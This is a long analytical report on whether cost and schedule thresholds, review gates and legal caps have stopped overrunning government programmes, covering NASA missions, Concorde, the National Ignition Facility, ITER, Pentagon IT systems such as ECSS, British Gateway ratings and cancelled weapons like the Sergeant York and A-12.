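By contrast, Congress let NASA continue the James Webb Space Telescope after its cost had far outgrown the original baseline, but put a legal cap on development spending. When the telescope later exceeded the cap too, Congress raised it, and NASA finished and launched the telescope.

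On paper, a cap written for a single project is about as strict as a stopping criterion can be. NASA had to ask Congress to change the limit, whereas under the general rule it can wait for the next budget line. POGO wants a similar explicit approval for weapons in critical breach. Congress approved the change for Webb, which suggests that an explicit vote may not end many programmes when the hardware is nearly finished.

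Orion, the capsule that carries astronauts on NASA's Artemis missions to the Moon, finished development about $3.5 billion over its $6.8 billion baseline. Its cost grew by about 51 per cent, more than VIPER's. It flew a crew around the Moon in April 2026.

NASA has also given new baselines to several smaller projects. These projects did not necessarily cross 30 per cent, because NASA's associate administrator can approve a new baseline for other reasons.

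| Project | Cost growth or new baseline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| James Webb Space Telescope | Far over its original baseline, then over its cap | Launched |
| Space Launch System | Over 30% by NASA's 2020 calculation | Flew in November 2022 |
| Orion | About 51% | Flew with a crew in April 2026 |
| VIPER | 41% | Cancelled in July 2024; flight planned for 2027 |
| NISAR, an American-Indian radar satellite | New baseline | Launched in July 2025 |
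| Low Boom Flight Demonstrator, a quiet supersonic aircraft | New baseline in January 2024 | Flew in October 2025 |
| Solar Electric Propulsion, a spacecraft engine | New baseline | In development; expects to miss its new date |

NASA cancelled one of the four projects known to have passed 30 per cent. This is not a reliable estimate of how often passing the threshold leads to cancellation, because the list is incomplete. In GAO's 2025 study, 23 projects reached at least 15 per cent, and some of those must have passed 30 per cent and continued.

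Some cancellations are hard to classify. NASA ended OSAM-1, a mission to service satellites in orbit, in March 2024. NASA Watch's *GAO Report* quotes the auditors on the mission's "history of poor cost and schedule performance", but this does not show that the 30 per cent rule played any part. In 2026, after a change of policy, NASA stopped or paused several Artemis projects, including a planned space station in lunar orbit that was still within its cost baseline.

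### Orion and the present portfolio

Breaching the limit has not been unusual. GAO's *NASA Assessments of Major Projects* (2020) put cost growth across the agency's major projects at about 31 per cent, which is above the threshold that is supposed to end a single programme.

The 2026 figures look better, but they depend heavily on Orion. GAO counted 18 projects in development, with combined overruns of nearly $4.7 billion, and Orion accounted for 73 per cent of that. Projects had added $501 million in overruns since the previous assessment, of which $261 million came from a seven-month delay to Orion's launch, or about $37 million a month.

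Next year's total should fall sharply, because GAO drops a project from the portfolio once it completes development. Removing Orion, NISAR and the supersonic aircraft will lower the total by about $4.1 billion, leaving roughly $0.6 billion of overruns before any new growth. The Webb telescope's launch was also a key factor in a fall of almost $5 billion in GAO's 2023 assessment. The total is a reasonable guide to the projects NASA is still building, but it can fall a great deal without NASA getting any better at controlling costs or stopping failing projects.

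### Concorde

Governments can also commit in advance to continuing a programme. The treaty in which Britain and France agreed to build Concorde, a supersonic airliner, had no clause letting either country withdraw. British ministers later wanted to cancel the aircraft but feared that France could sue and win damages.

Suppose each country still has to spend £100 million, and a country that leaves may owe its partner £80 million. Leaving then saves only £20 million, and the country gets no aircraft. A government might carry on even if it thinks the aircraft is worth much less than the £100 million left to spend. The two governments could still have agreed to stop together, but whichever proposed it first would have weakened its position in any argument over who should pay.

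The two countries left out the clause because each was about to spend heavily on an aircraft it could not finish alone, and an easy exit would have left the more committed partner exposed. NASA's international projects have a milder version of this problem, since cancelling one can strand a partner's hardware. The 2005 rule makes no special provision for that and leaves Congress to decide whether the partnership is worth the overrun.

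## What happened when fusion programmes missed their targets?

The US Energy Department cancelled a fusion experiment at Princeton in 2008, after its estimated cost had risen by about two-thirds. In 2012 a much larger project, the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California, missed its goal of achieving ignition, but the department kept it going. NIF achieved ignition in December 2022. This complicates the case for strict stopping criteria, because ending the project when it missed its goal would have prevented that later success.

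Fusion joins light atomic nuclei, usually of two heavy forms of hydrogen, into helium and releases a great deal of energy. NIF, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, fires 192 laser beams into a small metal cylinder, which gives off X-rays that crush a peppercorn-sized capsule of fuel. The *gain* is the energy the fuel releases divided by the energy the lasers deliver. Congress defined *ignition* for NIF as a gain above 1.

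Nobody knew how much laser energy this would take. Livermore's director, Kim Budil, recalled at an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026) that the physicist who proposed the method in the 1960s had predicted about 1,000 joules. NIF needed two million joules.

### The Energy Department's gates

The department reviews large construction projects at five gates called Critical Decisions. CD-0 approves the need for a project, CD-1 a design concept and cost range, CD-2 the baseline, CD-3 the start of construction and CD-4 the end of the project. A planned upgrade to NIF's laser passed CD-0 in September 2024 and was approaching CD-1 at the time of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's annual report (2026).

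These gates end with construction, so an experimental machine can pass all of them, as NIF did, and then fail to do what its builders promised. A programme can test the science only before construction, on a smaller machine, or afterwards, when the government has already spent most of the money, and NIF had tests of both kinds.

### What Nova had to show first

In 1986 a National Academy of Sciences committee advised the US government to fund laser fusion steadily for five years and then decide whether to continue. Congress and the Department of Energy gave the programme about 12 per cent less than the committee had recommended, and a second committee attributed slow progress partly to this shortfall. It is hard to hold a programme to a deadline when it has not received the funding on which the deadline was based.

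That second committee reported in the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Energy's Inertial Confinement Fusion Program* (1990). It thought an upgrade of Nova, Livermore's existing laser, could probably achieve ignition by the end of the decade for less than $400 million. But it wanted experiments on Nova to settle the main scientific doubts before the government committed to construction, which the committee thought could happen as early as 1994.

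Livermore listed those experiments in a document called the Nova technical contract, and the committee endorsed it. The contract had twelve milestones, seven for the behaviour of the cylinder and five for the capsule. It prescribed more research for some failures. If Nova missed certain milestones, for example, Livermore would speed up a related study of how the laser beams break up, to finish it before construction began.

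By June 1994 Nova had met eight of the twelve milestones to the satisfaction of the department's advisers, and the department approved the project. Livermore then discovered a problem with the cylinder it had planned to use. Material from the plastic lining would collect in the middle and spoil the implosion, so the designers removed the lining and filled the cylinder with gas. With the new design, Nova's results got worse. The National Research Council's *Scientific Readiness* (1997) gives the figures:

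| | Required of Nova | June 1994 | November 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser light scattered back out | Under 20% | Under 10% | 10–30%, less with smoothed beams |
| Temperature in the cylinder | 2.4–3.1 million °C | 2.6–3.1 million °C | 2.2 million °C |
| Shrinkage of the capsule's radius, in the hardest test | Up to 20-fold | 10-fold | 10-fold |

So the department had approved NIF partly because of tests of a design that NIF would not use. The 1997 committee still recommended going ahead. It pointed out that Nova had only ten beams, too few to squeeze a capsule evenly, and that capsules in a differently shaped cylinder had shrunk 24-fold. Smoothing the beams had reduced the scattered light to 9 per cent. The committee judged that the last capsule milestone did not justify a delay and that ignition would "likely be achieved, but cannot be guaranteed".

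These reasons were defensible, because Nova missing a milestone for having too few beams was weak evidence about how NIF would perform with 192. But the committee also relied on computer models to extrapolate from Nova to NIF, and those models turned out to be wrong.

Construction of the National Ignition Facility began in 1997. According to the American Institute of Physics's *National Ignition Facility Achieves Long-Sought Fusion Goal* (2022), the cost rose from about $1 billion to around $3.5 billion. The US Department of Energy had expected to finish in September 2003 but finished in March 2009.

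### The deadline of September 2012

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, ran a campaign to reach ignition. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* reported that the campaign's cost had grown from $1.6 billion to over $2 billion and that its end date had slipped by a year, to September 2012.

When the campaign ended, NIF had not ignited. Quintenz (2012), in *Inertial Fusion in NNSA*, reported that Livermore had met five of the campaign's seven key milestones. Those five covered preparing and starting the experiments: approving the facility for ignition shots, readying the instruments, starting the first full experiments, conducting a round of tuning experiments and running the laser at 1.8 megajoules (MJ). The two it missed, getting the fuel to heat itself and reaching a gain of 1, were the tests of whether fusion worked. The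 best shots released about 2 kilojoules, roughly a thousandth of the laser energy.

NNSA did not pay for the campaign by milestone, so the two failures did not cut off any money. (The Energy Department now does pay some private fusion companies this way.) *Senate Appropriations Committee Marks Up FY12 Budget* (2011) reproduces the committee's advance instruction that, if NIF did not achieve a gain above 1 by the end of fiscal 2012, NNSA had to submit a report by 30 November explaining the obstacles, the next steps and the effect on the weapons programme. The committee asked for "a revised schedule", so it already assumed that the work would continue.

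House appropriators sounded tougher, writing that NIF's considerable costs "will not have been warranted" if it became just a platform for routine experiments, according to AIP's *FY 2013 Appropriations Committee Reports* (2012). But in the same document they recommended $20 million more for the programme than the administration had requested.

The House also passed a clause that would have withheld half of NNSA's ignition research money until the agency either certified ignition or submitted a report, so NNSA could have received the full amount without achieving ignition. AIP's *FY 2013 National Defense Authorization Act* (2013) records that NNSA submitted the report and that negotiators, who said they were pleased with it, dropped the clause.

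NNSA reported that it was too early to know whether NIF could achieve ignition. The fuel was reaching only half the pressure that predictions required, according to *Report defines new path for NIF* (2012). NNSA proposed three years of work on the physics, followed by another assessment, and planned to give ignition only 40 per cent of NIF's shots in 2013. Missing the deadline therefore had a mild effect. Officials had told GAO beforehand that a miss would not immediately harm the weapons programme, so they had little reason to treat it as an emergency.

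The next assessment was gloomier. Physics Today's *NIF may never ignite, DOE admits* (2016) quotes NNSA's finding that no known design would "guarantee ignition on the NIF". The reviewers also criticised the computer models and the campaign's management. NNSA now aimed to determine by 2020 whether NIF could reach ignition at all, a goal it could meet either by achieving ignition or by giving a good explanation of why it had failed. Stephen Dean, president of the advocacy group Fusion Power Associates, complained that officials "don't want to be held to ignition".

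### Ignition after all

Better targets and instruments gradually raised the yield. It passed 50 kilojoules in 2017, about 25 times the 2012 level, according to *Written Testimony of Mark Herrmann* (Herrmann, 2018). Herrmann, then NIF's director, also warned Congress about a budget request that would have cut the national programme by more than 20 per cent. Such a cut might have ended the pursuit of ignition just as it was making progress, but by 2022 NNSA was spending $580 million a year on the programme, more than in 2012.

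| Shot | Laser energy | Fusion energy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2013 | About 1.8 MJ | 0.014 MJ | 0.008 |
| August 2021 | About 1.9 MJ | 1.35 MJ | 0.7 |
| 5 December 2022 | 2.05 MJ | 3.15 MJ | 1.5 |
| 7 April 2025 | 2.08 MJ | 8.6 MJ | 4.1 |

The final steps were fairly small. Livermore made the capsule's diamond shell about 10 per cent thicker, learned which defects in it mattered, and hardened the optics so that the laser could deliver more energy, according to Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility surpasses long-awaited fusion milestone* (2022). One laser shot still takes about 300 MJ from the grid, so NIF is far from producing useful electricity.

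The 1990 committee had hoped for a gain between 2 and 10 by the end of that decade. The 2025 shot was within that range, but a quarter of a century late. NIF has since had to limit its laser to 1.9 MJ because debris was damaging the optics. *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026) attributes this problem to delays in maintenance funding. Livermore hopes that the upgrade now going through the gates will start operating in 2032 and produce more than 30 MJ.

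### Was it right to continue?

Critics could fairly say in 2016 that NIF had failed its tests. Nova no longer met several of its milestones when construction began, the 2012 deadline had passed with ignition still far off, and officials who had promised ignition now promised only to find out whether it was possible. Stephen Bodner, a former head of the Navy's laser fusion programme, had predicted in 1995 that instabilities would prevent an even implosion, and he believed he had been proved right. The success in 2022 does not show that NNSA had good reason to be confident ten years earlier.

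However, a rule that ended the ignition work in September 2012 would have stopped a programme that later succeeded. The date was somewhat arbitrary, since experiments had been under way for only two years. The laser exceeded its specifications, and NNSA wanted to keep running it for weapons research, which made further attempts at ignition cheaper than at a machine with no other use.

NIF's late success is not enough to condemn a strict stopping rule. Suppose ten programmes miss their targets as badly as NIF did, and each needs another $3 billion to find out whether it can succeed. If one would succeed, stopping all ten saves $30 billion and loses one success. If five would succeed, stopping saves only $6 billion for each success lost, and looks much worse. NIF shows that such programmes can succeed, but it provides little evidence of whether the number is closer to one in ten or five in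 ten, and people are more likely to remember the programmes that succeeded.

A criterion based on progress might have worked better than a deadline for success. In 2012 NNSA could have promised to end the ignition work unless the yield grew tenfold in five years. NIF would have passed easily, while a stuck programme would have failed. The threshold is easier to choose in hindsight, though, and a programme can make rapid progress for years and still stall short of its goal.

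### The stellarator that the department stopped

The National Compact Stellarator Experiment was a much smaller machine, designed to hold hot fuel in place with elaborately twisted magnets. The department estimated its cost at about $70 million in 2002, then in 2005 set a baseline of $102 million, with completion due in July 2009. Orbach (2008) acknowledged in *Future of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory (PPPL)* that it was clear by late 2006 that the project would miss both the cost and the date.

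The cost estimate rose to $142 million in August 2007 and $152 million in February 2008, according to *Decision on U.S. Stellarator Nears* (2008). The project then proposed a new baseline of $170 million, with completion in August 2013. Instead, Raymond Orbach, the department's Under Secretary for Science, cancelled the project on 22 May 2008. The machine was about 55 per cent complete, and Physics Today's *US stellarator aborted* (2008) reported that about $92 million had been spent. Finishing it would have cost roughly another $78 million.

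The formal review mattered because the project could not finish within its baseline and only the department could approve a new one, although no law set a percentage overrun at which the project had to end. The decision followed 18 months of reviews by the university, the laboratory and the department, according to Princeton University's *PPPL to phase out compact stellarator experiment, upgrade spherical torus program* (2008). The baseline therefore worked as a moderately strong stopping criterion, and this time the official who could grant a reprieve refused.

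It is less clear why this project was cancelled and NIF was not. The size of the overrun clearly did not decide it, since NIF's cost more than tripled, while the stellarator's would have risen by two-thirds over its baseline. One difference is that Livermore had more to lose. Princeton had another fusion machine, which the department promised to upgrade, but Livermore had no comparable substitute for NIF. According to Victor Reis, a former head of the department's weapons programmes, NIF began as a way to sustain Livermore when the laboratory's purpose was in doubt after the Cold War. Two cases cannot prove that this difference determined which project survived.

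A programme can also end without failing a test. Livermore finished another large fusion machine, the Mirror Fusion Test Facility (MFTF-B), in 1986. It was meant to hold hot fuel in a long magnetic tube with stronger fields at both ends. The department was short of money for fusion and shut the machine down before it had run any experiments. Nobody learned whether it would have met its targets, so we can't tell from its closure whether the idea was failing.

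### ITER and the power of one member to stop

ITER is a large magnetic fusion experiment that seven members, including the United States and the European Union, are building in southern France. The United States left in the late 1990s, when ITER was still a design, because Congress refused to keep paying for it. This ended American spending for a while, but the other partners carried on with a cheaper version, and the United States rejoined in 2003.

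The 2006 ITER agreement made leaving harder. No member could withdraw during the first ten years, and the European Union, as host, cannot withdraw at all. A member that leaves must still pay its share of the construction cost. These terms are less rigid than the Concorde treaty, which had no exit clause, but the effect during construction is similar because a government that withdraws saves little and loses access to the machine.

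Congress has long worried about the cost of ITER. In 2011 the Senate Appropriations Committee noted that the Department of Energy expected to request $300 million to $400 million a year for the project from 2014 to 2016. The committee was then recommending only $335 million for the department's entire fusion science programme. It encouraged the department to find a solution that protected American laboratories and universities, but set no limit at which the United States would leave. Congress later required the Energy Secretary, Ernest Moniz, to recommend staying or leaving. In 2016 he recommended staying and reassessing two years later.

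In 2024 ITER's managers proposed a new baseline that moved the start of research to 2034. The previous plan aimed to turn the machine on in 2025. A delay that long might force a decision on a national project, but each ITER member can decide only about its own participation. Congress could pay less than the American share in any year, which would mostly delay the machine for everyone. It could also write a firm cost limit into law, and exceeding that limit might end American participation. The other six members could still finish without the United States, but they would have to replace any missing American parts.

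## Have review gates stopped failing government computing programmes?

Review gates have seldom stopped these programmes. A former American law required the Pentagon to certify any large information system that ran far over its cost or schedule, and officials did so in all 18 cases that GAO examined. White House reviews have ended a few projects, but more often they made troubled projects smaller or improved their management. In Britain a red rating mainly brings extra help. The Air Force did cancel ECSS, a logistics system that had cost about $1 billion, but only two years after the system breached the American law's limits.

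### Two research programmes of the 1980s

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project in 1982. The ministry wanted computers that could use many processors at once to draw logical conclusions from large stores of knowledge. It divided the ten-year plan into stages of three, four and three years, with a review of the aims between stages. Early hopes for machines that understood speech and pictures faded, and researchers concentrated on parallel hardware and its software.

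The researchers built the machines, but by 1992 ordinary workstations had become fast and cheap, and few companies wanted a special computer for logic. The ministry gave the software away and paid for a short follow-on project. The reviews had changed the work without shortening it. The stages mainly concerned what the researchers would build, so the project could stay on plan even as cheaper computers eliminated the demand for its machines.

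DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started its Strategic Computing initiative in 1983, partly in response to Japan. The initiative's published plan set dated milestones for several military applications, including a self-driving vehicle. In 1985 the vehicle followed a road near Denver at about walking pace, and went faster in later demonstrations. But its engineers had tuned it to one test road, and shadows or mud could still confuse it.

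DARPA ended the vehicle project in the late 1980s, after Jacob Schwartz took over the office that ran it and cut spending on artificial intelligence. The vehicle had passed its early road tests, so Schwartz probably did more to end the project than any missed milestone did.

### The critical-change rule

In 2006 Congress wrote a stopping criterion for the Pentagon's "major automated information systems", such as accounting, logistics and command software. By 2015 a system counted as major if it cost more than $40 million in any one year, $165 million to acquire or $520 million over its lifetime.

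The U.S. Code's *§ 2445c. Reports* required programme managers to report every quarter on any departure from the plan originally sent to Congress. A delay of six months to a year, or cost growth of 15 to 25 per cent, was a "significant change" and required a notice to Congress. A longer delay, a larger overrun, or a loss of performance that would undermine the system's purpose was a "critical change". The responsible official then had 60 days to evaluate the programme and its alternatives and send Congress a report certifying it.

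The certification was a little easier than the one for weapons. The official did not have to find that the programme was a higher priority than those whose funding would be cut to pay for it. A system could also qualify as essential to the efficient management of the Pentagon, a standard that accounting software can easily meet.

Unlike the weapons law, the rule did not make termination the default. If the report was late, the Pentagon could not commit money to major contracts, but the freeze ended as soon as Congress received the report. A programme would have stayed frozen if an official could not honestly certify it, but a late report only delayed it.

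Until 2014 a programme also had a critical change if it took more than five years to reach a "full deployment decision", the approval to install the system for all its users. Congress first counted the five years from an early review gate called milestone A, then from the first spending. From the end of 2011 it counted from milestone A again, but excluded delays caused by losing bidders' protests.

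This time limit had an advantage over the cost threshold because it could be applied without a reliable cost estimate. GAO's *DOD Major Automated Information Systems* (2016) notes that these programmes had spent an average of more than five years and $450 million before they set a baseline.

GAO found that 18 of 39 programmes had a critical change between December 2008 and June 2014. All 18 reports contained the full certification, but 16 missed the 60-day deadline and five took more than 200 days. The law required the late programmes to stop committing money to major contracts, but the Pentagon relied on them to comply and had no system for checking, even though a violation would also have broken the Antideficiency Act, which bars spending money that Congress has not made available.

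A new baseline could also hide the size of an overrun. The estimated lifetime cost of the Common Aviation Command and Control System, a Navy programme, rose from about $347 million in its first baseline to $2 billion, partly because its scope had grown. Full deployment slipped by almost 14 years, though the system was meeting its performance targets. But compared with the programme's 2010 baseline of $2.46 billion, the $2 billion estimate was 19 per cent lower.

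### ECSS

The Air Force wanted the Expeditionary Combat Support System (ECSS) to replace more than 420 ageing logistics systems and serve over 250,000 people. According to an Air Force review cited in *Root Cause Analysis of the Expeditionary Combat Support System Program* (Bliss, 2013), it had at least 28 times as many connections to other systems as any comparable system. Gary Bliss ran the Pentagon office that investigates why programmes fail, and he wrote the analysis after two senators asked why cancelling ECSS had taken so long.

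Officials had a chance to stop very early. The Air Force hired Oracle in October 2005, believing that three of the company's software products already worked together or could easily be made to. The Air Force then learned that connecting them would take much more work than it had expected. Officials discussed ending the contract and holding a new competition, but carried on.

In September 2009 the Pentagon restructured ECSS and told the Air Force to work only on the first of its four parts. Officials declared a critical change on 31 October 2010. The five-year limit probably prompted the declaration, because it was then counted from a programme's first spending, and the Oracle contract was five years old that month.

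Many senior officials already wanted to cancel ECSS. But Congress had recently set deadlines for the Air Force to get its accounts ready for an audit, and the new system might help meet them. The Pentagon restructured the programme again and certified that the management was adequate, although its own cost-estimating office still listed "weak government program management" as a concern in February 2011.

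The critical change did make officials measure the programme properly. They had previously tried *earned value management*, which compares the budgeted cost of completed work with its actual cost. If a team spends $12 million on work budgeted at $10 million, the method shows a $2 million overrun. In ECSS's records the two figures were equal in every period, so the method could never show an overrun, and the programme eventually dropped it.

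When the Pentagon approved more money in February 2011, it ordered better measurements. By September, they showed that the restructured programme was still missing its targets. The Air Force spent much of the following year studying alternatives. It recommended cancellation in November 2012, and the Pentagon agreed in December.

So the rule helped produce the evidence against ECSS, but the cost of continuing seems to have led to its cancellation. The Air Force estimated that another $1.1 billion would deliver only about a quarter of the original system, and not before 2020. Bliss puts the benefits of the first part at $677 million, about 5 per cent of the $12.3 billion expected from the whole programme. The programme office had kept describing the whole programme's benefits even after the Pentagon told it to build only the first part, and nobody had a current cost estimate for the rest.

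The audit deadlines, which had helped to save ECSS in 2010, helped to end it in 2012. Officials realised that the programme would miss them even after another restructuring, and that the Air Force would have to keep paying for the old systems in the meantime.

There was political pressure too. The Air Force's comptroller, Jamie Morin, told a Senate subcommittee he was "personally appalled at the limited capability" that the money had produced, according to FreightWaves' *Air Force laments IT crash*. Senate investigators later concluded that the programme had failed largely because the Air Force neglected to understand and redesign its own working methods before fitting software to them. Bliss had reached much the same conclusion.

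Bliss also defends part of the delay, arguing that officials needed convincing data before they abandoned something the Air Force still required. That argument is fair for the year after the second restructuring but weaker for the years before, when the programme could have collected the data and didn't.

### How Congress abolished the rule

In December 2014, two years after the Pentagon cancelled ECSS, Congress weakened the rule by downgrading a missed five-year limit to a "significant change", which required only a notice. In its explanation, reproduced in Wifcon's *Recharacterization of Changes to Major Automated Information System Programs*, the Senate committee described the change but gave no reason for it.

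In November 2015 Congress removed the five-year limit and, in the same act, told the Pentagon to issue guidance requiring programmes to set a baseline within two years of starting. An early baseline makes overruns visible sooner, so this could have been a good exchange. But in December 2016 Congress repealed the whole critical-change rule, effective 30 September 2017.

The motive for the repeal is not entirely clear. Pentagon officials had complained that 60 days was too short to evaluate a programme and clear a report to Congress. The act that repealed the rule also abolished the office of the Pentagon's acquisition chief and divided its work between new offices. GAO's *DOD Major Automated Information Systems* (2018) describes the reorganisation as a shift from overseeing programmes to directing major investments. Dropping a reporting rule would suit that aim, but this is only circumstantial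 evidence of the motive.

The Pentagon had meanwhile divided its 34 major information systems into two groups with different policies. The policy for the 24 non-business systems still required baselines and thresholds for cost and schedule risk. The policy for the ten business systems, a group that would have included ECSS, required neither.

Officials could still cancel a programme without the rule. The Secretary of the Air Force ended another information system in January 2018, according to GAO.

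### The TechStat reviews

In January 2010 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, began holding face-to-face meetings called TechStats about troubled computing projects across the government. Officials reviewed the evidence on a project and could decide to fix, halt or terminate it. OMB soon told agencies to run their own TechStats.

By April 2013 OMB had held 79 TechStat reviews on 55 projects, according to GAO's *Information Technology* (2013). It had reviewed only 30 of the 162 projects that agencies rated as medium or high risk.

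The reviews ended few projects. Miller's *OMB course corrects 16 IT projects* reports results for 16 of 26 projects on a high-risk list. OMB and the agencies scaled back eight and terminated one, a Homeland Security system for processing insurance claims that had cost $40 million over seven years. The other seven continued.

OMB credited the TechStats with almost $4 billion in savings, but did not give GAO the evidence to check that figure. GAO also looked at reviews that four departments ran themselves, and found documents supporting about $22.2 million in savings. The two figures cover different reviews, so the second does not disprove the first.

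The December 2014 act that weakened the Pentagon's five-year limit made reviews of high-risk projects a legal requirement for other agencies. According to GAO's summary of the act, a project that is still high-risk a year after its review should receive no more development money until the agency's chief information officer finds that the causes of the risk have been dealt with and the remaining work can be completed on time and on budget.

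This is much closer to a stopping criterion than the original meetings were, but the year starts only when someone holds the review, and GAO found in 2024 that agencies had not completed the required reviews.

### Britain's gates and red ratings

The British government introduced Gateway reviews in 2001. People from outside a project examine it at fixed points, from the first business case to the finished service, and advise the official in charge. Britain later added regular ratings for its largest projects: green if success looks likely, amber if there are significant problems that seem manageable, and red if success appears unachievable without urgent action.

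The National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA, 2026) now publishes the ratings. At the end of March 2026 it listed 189 projects, of which 34 were red, 109 were amber, 29 were green and 17 were exempt from publication. Only 22 were computing projects, although many of the others depend on software.

Forty-two projects had left the list during the previous year. Twenty-six had delivered what they promised, seven had closed early, and the rest had been replaced or no longer qualified. Only three of the 42 had a red rating.

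So at most three red-rated projects closed early, or no more than about 10 per cent of the 31 rated red in the previous year's report. At least four of the seven early closures therefore involved projects without a red rating.

NISTA uses a red rating to decide which projects need expert help, not as a reason to stop them, and says that red "does not mean failure". That is sensible for an early project whose costs and design are not yet settled. It also makes it easier for project leaders, who supply many of the ratings themselves, to report honestly. If a red rating normally led to termination, they would have a strong reason to report amber.

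From April 2026 the government reduced the central list to about 80 projects and left departments to manage the others. NISTA can now concentrate on the hardest cases, but more than 100 projects have lost a central rating without finishing or closing.

### The NHS National Programme for IT

The National Programme for IT, Britain's best-known computing failure, went through many Gateway reviews. The government launched it in 2002, mainly to give every patient in England an electronic record. It divided the country into regions and hired a large supplier for each, so that hospitals would receive standard systems instead of choosing their own.

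Hospitals found that the standard systems did not suit them, and the software arrived years late. Accenture, one of the main suppliers, left in 2006, and the contract with another, Fujitsu, ended in 2008 after a dispute. The programme missed its original 2010 target for completing the records, but the government continued with the remaining suppliers.

The Major Projects Authority, a predecessor of NISTA, reviewed the programme in 2011 and found that it could not deliver what the government had originally intended. That September, ministers announced that they would dismantle it. The review appears to have helped end the programme, though only nine years after its launch. The government had also changed in 2010, and the new one was cutting public spending and had no reason to defend its predecessor's scheme.

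Even then the programme did not stop completely. The national network and several shared services worked, and the NHS kept them. The government also stayed in a large contract with the supplier CSC because officials feared that cancelling it might cost more than completing it, much as ministers had feared with Concorde.

### Is software easier to stop?

Software programmes ought to be easier to stop in some ways, because they leave no half-built machine behind and the system they were meant to replace is usually still running. The Air Force could go back to modernising its old logistics systems, much as the Space Force later went back to modernising its existing GPS control system when the Pentagon cancelled OCX.

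Software is also easier to shrink than a rocket, which is of little use without all its stages. A department can drop some functions from an accounting system and keep the rest. Half of the 16 projects in Miller's article got smaller. Among 15 Pentagon systems that GAO studied in 2018, the largest fall in estimated cost was $1.6 billion, or 41 per cent. Such falls came largely from cuts in scope. A count of terminations leaves out these partial stops.

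On the other hand, it is hard to tell how much work remains on a software project. Unlike a rocket with missing parts, a program can look nearly complete and still need years of work once its users try it. ECSS ran for years without reliable measures of progress. Setting new baselines can make the problem worse by hiding overruns, and GAO found that 11 of 16 important federal computing projects had done so during development.

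The available counts don't show that governments stop software much more readily than weapons:

| Warning | Projects that received it | Projects stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Critical-change report, 2008–2014 | 18 | None at certification; ECSS later |
| Early TechStat reviews | 16 | 1 |
| British red rating, previous year's report | 31, of all kinds | At most 3 |
| Critical breach of the weapons law, 1997–2024 | About 60 breaches | 4 |

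These comparisons are rough because a red rating is a milder warning than a critical breach and other programmes among the 18 may have ended later. But if software were far easier to stop, at least one of the three computing and mixed lists would probably contain many more terminations.

ECSS offers some support for both views. Poor measurement probably kept it going until 2011, and the Air Force could fall back on its old systems in 2012. The Navy successfully introduced a similar system in the same period, after trying out its methods in three smaller pilot projects. Pilots give reviewers better evidence than progress reports do, because they show whether real users can do their work with the software.

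## When large programmes were stopped, what stopped them?

Governments end large programmes more often than the record of stopping criteria suggests. *Influences on the Timing and Frequency of Cancellations and Truncations* (McNicol, 2017) counts 312 major American weapons programmes that entered full development between 1965 and 2009, of which the government cancelled 58, or nearly one in five. Breaches of the Nunn-McCurdy Act can explain only a handful of these cancellations. Other programmes ended because of a failed test, a new official with little reason to defend them, a vote in Congress or a change of policy. Cancellations were much more common when the defence budget was falling.

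### A failed test: the Sergeant York gun

The Sergeant York was an anti-aircraft gun on a tank chassis, meant to protect troops from helicopters and low-flying aircraft. The Army wanted 614 quickly, for about $4 billion. It told the competing companies to build the gun from proven parts, cut back testing before production and agreed fixed prices with the winner, Ford Aerospace, for the first three yearly orders. GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986) points out that the Army had to place each order by a set date, whether or not tests had shown that the gun worked. This was almost the opposite of a stopping criterion, because officials who waited for better evidence would lose the agreed price.

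GAO urged caution in January 1980, before the Army chose between two prototypes. The Pentagon responded to this warning and later ones by saying that the risks did not justify a delay. The Army ordered 146 guns before anyone had tested one in realistic battlefield conditions.

In September 1984 Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, postponed further orders for the gun until tests were complete. Congress then attached a written condition to the funding. According to Time, Weinberger could have it only if he certified that the gun "meets or exceeds the performance specifications of its contract". The gun met 141 of the 163 specifications the Army tested.

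The Army concluded from the battlefield tests that the gun was significantly better than the weapon it would replace. The Pentagon's operational test office, which Congress had created in 1983 and which was independent of the Army, concluded that the gun was only marginally better than the available weapons and unsuitable for combat. Weinberger accepted the test office's view and cancelled the gun on 27 August 1985, saying it was not worth the cost.

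Congress's condition probably made it harder for Weinberger to continue the programme. A Secretary can argue that managers will control a programme's costs in future, but Weinberger could hardly certify that the gun met its specifications after it had missed 22 of them. He also had political reasons to stop the programme, since members of Congress were pressing him to cut weak programmes and reduce the deficit.

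The Army still wanted to finish a smaller fleet of 263 guns. A retired general told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that most of the money for the third year's production "had been sunk", so the return on finishing would be very high. Weighing only the remaining cost against the benefit is reasonable if the guns were useful, but that was in dispute. Weinberger said that cancellation would save $3 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *DIVAD gun gets the axe* (1985). That figure seems to assume the full purchase, so cancelling the smaller fleet would have saved less.

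A cost limit would probably not have stopped the Sergeant York, because its costs stayed fairly stable until the end. OCX, the GPS control system, also ended after failing tests, though it had overrun badly.

### A new Secretary: the A-12

The A-12 was a radar-evading attack aircraft that McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics were developing for the Navy's carriers under a $4.8 billion contract. Bangor Daily News' *Susan Collins* (2013) puts the cost of the whole programme at $57 billion. Dick Cheney inherited the programme when he became Secretary of Defense in 1989.

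The people closest to the A-12 hid its problems. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The A-12, Settled At Last*, the Navy and the contractors each kept two sets of books, one accurate and one to show the other side. The contractors feared that admitting the overruns would put them in default, and the Navy's managers feared it would undo the fixed price and leave the Navy with the bill.

Cheney therefore told Congress that the A-12 was on time and on budget. When the press reported otherwise in 1990, he ordered an investigation, and in January 1991 he cancelled the aircraft, which was 18 months late and about $1.4 billion over budget.

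Cheney had some stake in the aircraft because he had vouched for it to Congress, but he had not chosen it and now had good reason to distrust its defenders. Days before the decision, the Los Angeles Times' *Fate of Navy Stealth Jet Expected by Monday* reported that the Secretary of the Navy would probably recommend absorbing some of the overrun and buying fewer aircraft over a longer period. The Pentagon has treated many other troubled programmes that way. Cheney also had to submit a budget that Monday, so he could not easily postpone the decision.

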